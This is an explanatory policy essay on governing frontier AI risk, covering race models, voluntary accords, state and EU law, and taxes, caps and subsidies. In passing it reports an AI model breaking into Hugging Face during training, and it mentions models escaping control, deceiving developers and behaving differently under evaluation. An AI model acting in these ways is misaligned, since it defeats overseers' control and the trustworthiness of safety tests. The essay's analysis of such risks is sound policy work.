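Each company also decides for itself whether its exception applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI is so vague about how sure it must be of its safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's update an improvement, but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

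The argument that a rival has already done the damage is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little danger. But every powerful model could escape its developer. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the second nearly doubles the danger. Google partly recognises this difference by listing rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk of misuse, but not as a reason to release a model that might act against its developers. OpenAI's exception covers every category of danger the company formally tracks, including AI that improves itself.

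### Does it help if one company holds back?

Anthropic said it made the rewrite because it worried that careless developers would set the pace if a careful one paused alone, though it added that this had not yet happened. Gan's race model is a rough check on this argument. In its main case, three labs each use half their computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

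Gan had one lab cut that share to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set. Its two rivals slowed only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 57 per cent. It would have fallen to 6 per cent if all three had made the same cut, so one lab acting alone achieved 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule.

Most of this reduction comes directly from the one lab's own slowdown. The total hazard at full speed is 1.39, and each lab causes a third of it, or 0.46. When one lab almost stops, its part falls to 0.02 and the total to 0.94, which gives a 61 per cent chance of catastrophe. The other 4 percentage points come from the rivals slowing down too. With one competitor nearly out, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from one in three to about even. Each therefore has more to lose from a catastrophe, and a longer lead adds proportionally less to its expected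 winnings.

Gan found that rivals slow down after a small cut only if the prize is more than N(N−2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is 3 times with three labs and 8 times with four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

In Gan's main case, a company that holds back alone makes the world considerably safer, which counts against Anthropic's argument. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful. Anthropic could still be right if the company that paused was the safest one, and its customers and best researchers moved to reckless competitors.

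The loss a lab takes by holding back is a bigger obstacle. The table applies Gan's formula for a lab's expected worth, which accounts for the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything. Values are scaled so that a lab is worth 100 when all three race.

| Situation | Worth of each lab that holds back | Worth of each lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 |
| One holds back alone | 79 | 210 |
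| All three hold back | 330 | – |
| Two hold back and one cheats | 170 | 570 |

A lab that holds back alone loses about a fifth of its value and more than doubles the value of its rivals. All three labs would be far better off if they all held back, but each could then gain even more by breaking its promise. The lab that does so in the last row of the table uses 5 per cent of its computing power for capability research, while the others stay at 0.06 per cent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, even if every lab made it.

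### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed to set up:

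1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. This includes checking for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

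This is a sensible design. OpenAI's monitoring missed some training runs before its models broke into Hugging Face, and a second team whose only job was finding gaps in the monitoring might have found that gap.

However, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

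The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
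| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to spot a company that does nothing. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the results either, so a company could hire an auditor in December, receive an alarming report in the spring and keep it secret.

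The accord will probably change some companies much more than others. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so forming a good one would be real progress.

#### Why more safety work doesn't end the race

The accord covers safety measures but sets no limit on speed. Gan modelled the effect of raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power without such a limit. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4.1 per cent.

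The extra spending has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Five times the computing power therefore produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge each month (0.5 + 0.5 × √5). Even so, Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 46 per cent if the labs kept their old speed.

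Companies don't keep to a pledge or agreement to hold back. As in Gan's test of more productive safety research, they speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power and finishing in about 16 months instead of 18. This cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

In this case, labs devote 75 per cent to capabilities and 25 per cent to safety, which leaves nothing for customers. The model allows this because it leaves out labs' income from customers. Real companies need that income, so they would have less room to speed up, and a safety requirement might work better than Gan's figure suggests. A fall of 21 percentage points would also be a large achievement by ordinary standards.

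### Testing by the government

Several companies have also agreed to let the government examine their models before release. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

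The next month, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

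A developer loses much less by waiting a month if its rivals wait too. In Gan's main case, finishing a month behind two level rivals reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent and lowers its expected worth by about 2.5 per cent. If all three finish a month later, their chances stay the same. A testing period that every developer accepts could therefore catch dangerous faults without putting careful companies at a disadvantage.

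Voluntary government testing would do little to slow the race, because a company can use a model to help build the next one while officials are still testing it. It is also unclear how voluntary the cooperation is. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model that June, so developers had good reason to think that officials could compel them.

### Why ask for a slowdown and keep racing?

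In the weeks before 11 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI. In the same fortnight, both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

A company can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so this need not be hypocrisy. In the table of expected worth, a lab gets 330 when all hold back, 100 when all race, and 79 when it alone holds back. The papers are therefore weak evidence of how much either company would give up for safety. A company's support for a specific rule that took away its own lead would be much better evidence.

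In 2018 OpenAI pledged that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Askell and colleagues give this as an example of a company trying to avoid a dangerous race. If OpenAI kept the promise, the race would have one less competitor at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough, and a company is unlikely to judge a longtime rival generously.

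### What makes cooperation likely?

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with four payoffs. A company gets a if everyone cooperates on safety, b if it cooperates and the others don't, c if it cheats while the others cooperate, and d if everyone cheats. If it thinks the others will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1−p)b > pc + (1−p)d

Five conditions favour cooperation: companies trust one another (high p), gain a lot if all cooperate (high a), lose little if they cooperate and others cheat (high b), gain little by cheating (low c), and suffer badly if everyone cheats (low d).

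In the example based on Gan's model, a is 330, b is 79, c is 570 and d is 100. Cheating then has the higher payoff at every value of p, so even complete trust would not lead a self-interested lab to cooperate. Trust becomes useful only once cheating is less profitable. If inspections and penalties reduced the payoff from cheating, c, from 570 to 300, a lab should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 41 per cent chance that the others will.

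The table applies the five conditions to today's leading AI companies.

| Condition | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Published safety frameworks and, soon, outside auditors | Companies have weakened earlier pledges and keep their best models private |
| A large gain if all cooperate | OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a slowdown | Investors and expensive computing contracts require fast growth |
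| A small loss if others cheat | Anthropic has enough cash to survive a delay | Customers and researchers can move to a rival |
| A small gain from cheating | Customers can switch back if a careful rival catches up | A hidden lead may grow if AI helps to build better AI |
| A large loss if all cheat | A catastrophe could ruin every company | Company leaders disagree about how likely one is |

The gain from cheating looks like the hardest of these to fix. Companies do much of their most important work on internal models that rivals can't see, and Fudenberg and Koh found that an agreement can break down when cheating takes too long to detect. A useful agreement would have to cover training and internal use as well as public releases.

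Vague promises cause a similar problem. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is unclear, companies may not be able to tell whether anyone has broken it. The "minimum internal standards" due in January have this weakness if each company writes its own, because rivals can't accuse a company of breaking a standard it was free to set as low as it liked.

Companies also have a reason to start cooperating early, because repeated dealings let them build trust and punish cheating. If AI progress becomes so fast that a single lead decides the competition, a company that gets cheated will have no later chance to respond.

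### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

Competition law exists to stop rivals from making deals at their customers' expense. In the US, courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

An agreement to use the same test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models would probably get this more lenient treatment. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train a bigger model for a year would look much more like a limit on output. Customers who sued over it and won could collect three times their losses.

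A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because they can protect the companies that make them, especially if they also keep out new competitors. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of having conspired for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting to this.

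But antitrust law can also discourage agreements that would benefit outsiders. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the federal government planned to require. It dropped the case a few months later, but an investigation alone can deter cautious companies from making such agreements.

In the White House accord, the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise competition concerns. A president's signature on a voluntary agreement doesn't exempt the companies from competition law.

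The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives cooperating companies partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and companies can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the government within 90 days of making a written agreement. However, the Act doesn't clearly cover a joint pause.

Several proposals could make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law already allows. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he says his model can't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Congress could also copy an exemption it created in 2006 for companies developing medicines against pandemics and biological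 attacks. That exemption let companies discuss plans together at meetings called by the health department, but they needed official approval for any agreement they reached.

That last approach seems the most promising for AI. Officials could attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an end date, which would make it harder for companies to use safety as a cover for higher prices. The approach would still protect companies only from American law, and a pause by American companies wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals.

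### Two industries that policed themselves

American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, when the industry was trying to recover its reputation after the Bhopal disaster. Members signed up to codes on pollution, accidents and emergency planning. In the early years, no outside inspector had to check that members followed the codes, and those that didn't faced no real punishment from the programme.

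In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members released more toxic pollution than other companies of similar size and type, and they reduced it more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what it requires.

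A simple comparison could be unfair to the programme, since companies with the worst problems may have had the most reason to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study, and still found that membership increased pollution by about 16 per cent. But in separate work, they found that it greatly reduced accidents at members' plants. This difference makes sense if companies were acting mainly in their own interest, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

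The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident, has a better reputation. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit and grade each plant every couple of years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but lets chief executives see how they compare with one another. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

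Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. INPO wasn't solely responsible, because the government also tightened its rules over the same period. But owners had an unusually strong reason to take each other's safety seriously, since another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

Even then, pressure from other companies wasn't always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO has done better than Responsible Care because it works with a regulator that can monitor the industry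 and impose serious penalties.

AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO's inspections. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could show other companies how their plants worked without losing customers. OpenAI would take a much greater risk by showing its training methods to Google's engineers, so AI companies need independent inspectors who can keep secrets. Voluntary membership also lets the most careless companies stay out, as many DNA suppliers have stayed out of voluntary screening.

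For now, the White House accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Each company hires its own auditor, can keep the findings private and faces no penalty for ignoring them. To make the accord more like INPO, the companies could let the same auditors grade all of them on one scale. They could also let the auditors tell a regulator with the power to stop the work when a company ignores a serious warning.

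## What can governments require, tax or subsidise?

An AI company that ignores its auditor today breaks a promise to the White House but no law. Governments can give companies stronger reasons to comply. In the earlier example, a company worth $800 billion refuses a $1 billion safeguard that would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save its owners only $0.4 billion. A government would have to give the owners at least another $0.6 billion of incentive to adopt it. It could expose the refusal to public criticism, fine the company or keep its model off the market. It could also tax the danger, subsidise the safeguard or change how many companies are racing.

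### Making companies publish their safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a summary of the risk assessment for each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the dangers from models they use internally.

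SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but sets no minimum level of safety. California's attorney general can therefore enforce in court commitments that would otherwise be voluntary. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It also has a reason to write a vague framework, because a strict one gives it more ways to break the law.

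This kind of vagueness was at issue in an early dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

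New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets up a state office to oversee them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois as a state with such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should at least adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The fines are tiny for the largest developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such a fine can't make up the missing $0.6 billion, so disclosure has to work mainly by informing other people. Customers, insurers or journalists may react to a bad report, and legislatures can use the information to write better laws.

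*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, since lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also says California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of an incident may be too narrow for that. It counts loss of control if somebody dies or is injured, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a model that broke into another company without hurting anyone might not qualify.

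### Making carelessness expensive

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking its safeguards, then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

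A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the European Commission can challenge.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now also demand information, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use these powers against a popular product.

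| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
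| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

A European fine is large enough to affect the company's decision. A company with $60 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.8 billion. If skipping the safeguard broke the law, and the company expected a one in three chance of paying the full fine, the expected fine would equal the missing $0.6 billion. If it expected a lower chance, it would still skip the safeguard. The fine also wouldn't deter the company if the rules were too vague to show that this safeguard was required.

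### Who decides whether a model is safe enough to release?

A government can also keep a model off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 60-day delay would cost the developer $600 million. A developer that expected to be refused would therefore buy the safeguard in advance.

The US government has already reviewed an AI model informally before its broad release. At its request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, and the broad launch came only after the administration had given "the green light", in the words of an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The review was officially voluntary. Senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable process needs a law, so that companies and their customers know the rules.

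*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
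| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No advanced model goes on sale without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Set through licensing | Set by the government and binding |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe a new liability regime only for the SAFE AI Act. The regime would cover models' unintended actions against outsiders. The bill also applies to models that a company uses only internally. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

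The bill's biggest weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff lasts in Gan's main race scenario.

Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Like the DNA screening bills, any of the three that don't pass by January 2027 will have to start again. The sponsors also disagree with some colleagues about overriding state laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies would find a single national standard easier to follow, but if Congress set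 a weak one and overrode state laws, the states couldn't add stronger rules.

### Could private inspectors do the work?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and obey its rules. A regulator would lose its licence if the developers under it had too many failures.

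This could bring in experts whom government salaries can't attract, and private regulators could change their methods without waiting for a new law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He thinks attempts to write perfect, permanent rules will fail, and he wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

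But developers may choose whichever inspector is easiest to please. Good evidence of this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random to half of them, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

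An AI regulator could copy these methods cheaply. Judging private inspectors by results would be harder, because even a bad inspector could go decades without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge them by more frequent events, such as near misses or cases where its own testers defeat a safeguard the inspector had approved.

A government might be able to test frontier AI models itself instead of relying on a private market. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

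### Taxing the danger

Economists' standard remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the expected harm. Suppose the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is 0.2 per cent without the safeguard and 0.15 per cent with it. The company's owners can lose at most $800 billion, so outsiders would bear the other $4.2 trillion.

| | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax (expected harm to outsiders) | $8.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
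| Owners' own expected loss | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | – | $1 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $8.5 billion |

The tax makes the safeguard worth buying even if no official knows that it exists. If the engineers found a cheaper safeguard that worked equally well, the company would switch to it. Because the company pays the tax before an accident, it can't avoid it by going bankrupt afterwards, as it could with damages.

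The tax works only if it falls when the company becomes safer. A simple tax on revenue or computing power would be the same with or without the safeguard, so it wouldn't lead the company to build more carefully, though the company might build less.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well. If officials thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, the safeguard would reduce the tax by only $0.21 billion. The owners' total gain would be $0.61 billion, so the company would not buy the safeguard.

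The tax's effect also depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is. Suppose the safeguard costs $2.3 billion. A company that agrees with the official estimate expects to gain $2.5 billion from the safeguard, so it buys it. A company that thinks a disaster is impossible counts only the $2.1 billion tax cut, so it doesn't. The government would have to tax the optimistic company more, but it can't observe what managers believe. Choi and colleagues report that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a formal model. The three economists propose regulating in two stages instead, with one set of rules for experiments and another for public release.

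Like strict liability, a tax on all the harm could hold back useful products. For example, a safe product might bring its developer $1 billion in profit and its customers another $2 billion of value beyond what they pay. Choi and colleagues show that, in this case, a company without rivals would launch at the right time if it bore a third of the harm, the same as its share of the benefits, but too late if it bore all the harm.

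### Limiting the quantity instead

When a government can't set the right tax, it can limit the dangerous activity directly. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit is safer than a tax if slightly exceeding the right amount of the activity would do far more harm than falling slightly short of it. This condition plausibly holds for AI if danger rises sharply once models can do most AI research.

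California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, is the most direct attempt at such a limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain its two main rules, which would start in April 2027:

- **A cap on research.** Developers could use only a certain share of their computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
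- **A delay on internal use.** For a set period after a model's last training, its developer could test it, sell it or use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to speed up AI research.

The bill's rules would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier because he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

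The delay on internal use would discourage a company from keeping its best model private to get ahead of competitors. The cap resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which limits the share of computing power that each lab spends on capabilities. In his main case, that share has to fall from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent, so a mild cap might achieve little. A company could also do more research under a percentage cap by buying more chips for its customers to use.

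### Subsidising safety without speeding up the race

A subsidy of slightly more than $0.6 billion would also persuade the company to buy the safeguard. Taxpayers would gain, since the safeguard prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. But subsidies make a dangerous business more profitable and may attract new competitors. They also reward a company for claiming that it wouldn't buy the safeguard without a subsidy.

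Governments often subsidise AI in a less targeted way, by helping companies get cheap computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this affects safety. In the model, competitors divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them win. Cheaper computing power lets them buy more of both. When competitors are evenly matched, the subsidy makes a disaster more likely if extra computing power increases performance faster than it increases safety.

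For example, suppose every lab gets twice as much computing power for both performance and safety work. Its model becomes twice as powerful and twice as hard to control, but its safety team achieves only 1.4 times as much. Safety then falls by 30 per cent relative to what the model needs, even though the lab uses twice as much computing power for it. Cheap computing power would help if safety work gained more from it than performance did.

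Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor could make a disaster as unlikely as the government wished, because a company with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. Subsidising the more productive company often worked better than subsidising its rivals, as did subsidising a company that took the danger much more seriously than the others. But subsidising a company that was only slightly more cautious often increased the risk, probably because it made the contest closer. A government would therefore need to know which company was more cautious, and by how much.

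Subsidising only safety work avoids part of this problem because it makes safety cheaper without making performance cheaper. Labs may still respond to better safety by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model. The money probably does the most good when it funds research that any developer can use, because companies have the least reason to pay for that themselves.

### When should society adopt a risky technology slowly?

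In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly society should adopt a powerful new technology. In their model, the technology makes each industry that uses it more productive, but nobody knows at first whether it can cause a disaster. A disaster does more damage when more industries depend on the technology, and some of those industries can't easily go back to their old methods. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

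Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that a technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a visible disaster at a rate of 20 per cent a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 14 per cent, and after ten years to 5 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and accelerate as the estimated danger falls.

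When a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. If the damage it could do is large and grows with its power, rapid progress makes it riskier to rely on the technology before anyone knows whether it is safe.

The best policy also differs between industries. An AI that translates novels can do much less damage than one that runs a power grid, so it makes sense to allow AI in translation long before allowing it to run the grid. A single tax on all uses helps, but generally isn't enough, since companies may value the technology most where it is most dangerous.

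The argument for gradual adoption depends on society learning while it waits. If a danger appears only when people use the technology widely, society learns less from a slow start. The argument is also weaker if the main danger comes from training and testing powerful models, as in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because that danger exists before any industry adopts the models.

### Changing who is in the race

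Governments can also influence the number and kind of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find four policies that improve welfare under some conditions.

| Policy | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Allowing mergers | The industry shares a fixed pool of staff and computing power, and rivalry pushes too much of it into speed |
| Limiting resources | There are so many firms that each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway |
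| Helping firms to bind themselves | A firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, and they respond by slowing down too |
| Running a cautious public project | The project puts safety first, and private firms become more careful in response |

Limits on resources can backfire when there are few firms, so Dziuda, a co-author of the paper, suggests to UChicago Harris both reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

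The case for mergers is the weakest of these. Going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent in Gan's main case, but raises it from 39 to 42 per cent in Polborn's example. Mergers would also leave customers with less choice and concentrate power, and these harms are easier to predict than the safety benefit.

A public project could gain more by sharing its safety findings than by beating private developers. It would need protection from politicians who wanted it to win, or it would become another competitor.

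### Objections to regulation

#### Regulators know less than developers

An agency that doesn't understand the models it reviews may approve a dangerous one or block a safe one. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with every release.

A regulator doesn't have to know more than the company if the company has to prove that its product is safe. Drug regulators can tell whether a trial was convincing without having developed the drug themselves. AI lacks an equally reliable test, especially for models that might behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Putting evaluators inside companies would help, and so would more funding for regulators. In 1992, Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies for reviews. The agency then hired more staff and roughly halved its typical approval time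 within a decade.

#### Companies may write the rules

Lobbying has already changed some of these laws. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the tech industry got California to weaken SB 53 before it passed. Winshell (2025) also reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections.

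Anthropic has circulated a federal bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

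Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's proposals could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster amounts to $50 billion of expected harm, but officials might struggle to show that the disaster was imminent. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and says it has been advocating for them with federal and state lawmakers since June.

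Without a law, companies write all the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. Other protections against company influence include paying inspectors from a common fund and letting states set stricter rules than Congress does. Exempting small developers makes it harder for large ones to use the rules against them, but a small company with a dangerous model should not be exempt.

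#### Delay costs lives and growth

About 60 million people die every year. If better AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. A regulator may overlook these deaths because the victims never learn that a treatment came late.

Whether the delay is worth it depends mainly on the worst risks. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today, on average. But if the worst plausible disaster killed one person in a thousand, the delay would have to lower its chance by 7.5 percentage points to break even. People who disagree only about the risk of extinction can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the delay.

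A month's review is much easier to justify than a year's pause. On the same assumptions, it would lead to 50,000 deaths, but would be expected to save as many lives if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 160,000. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during the review.

#### Foreign competitors may not comply

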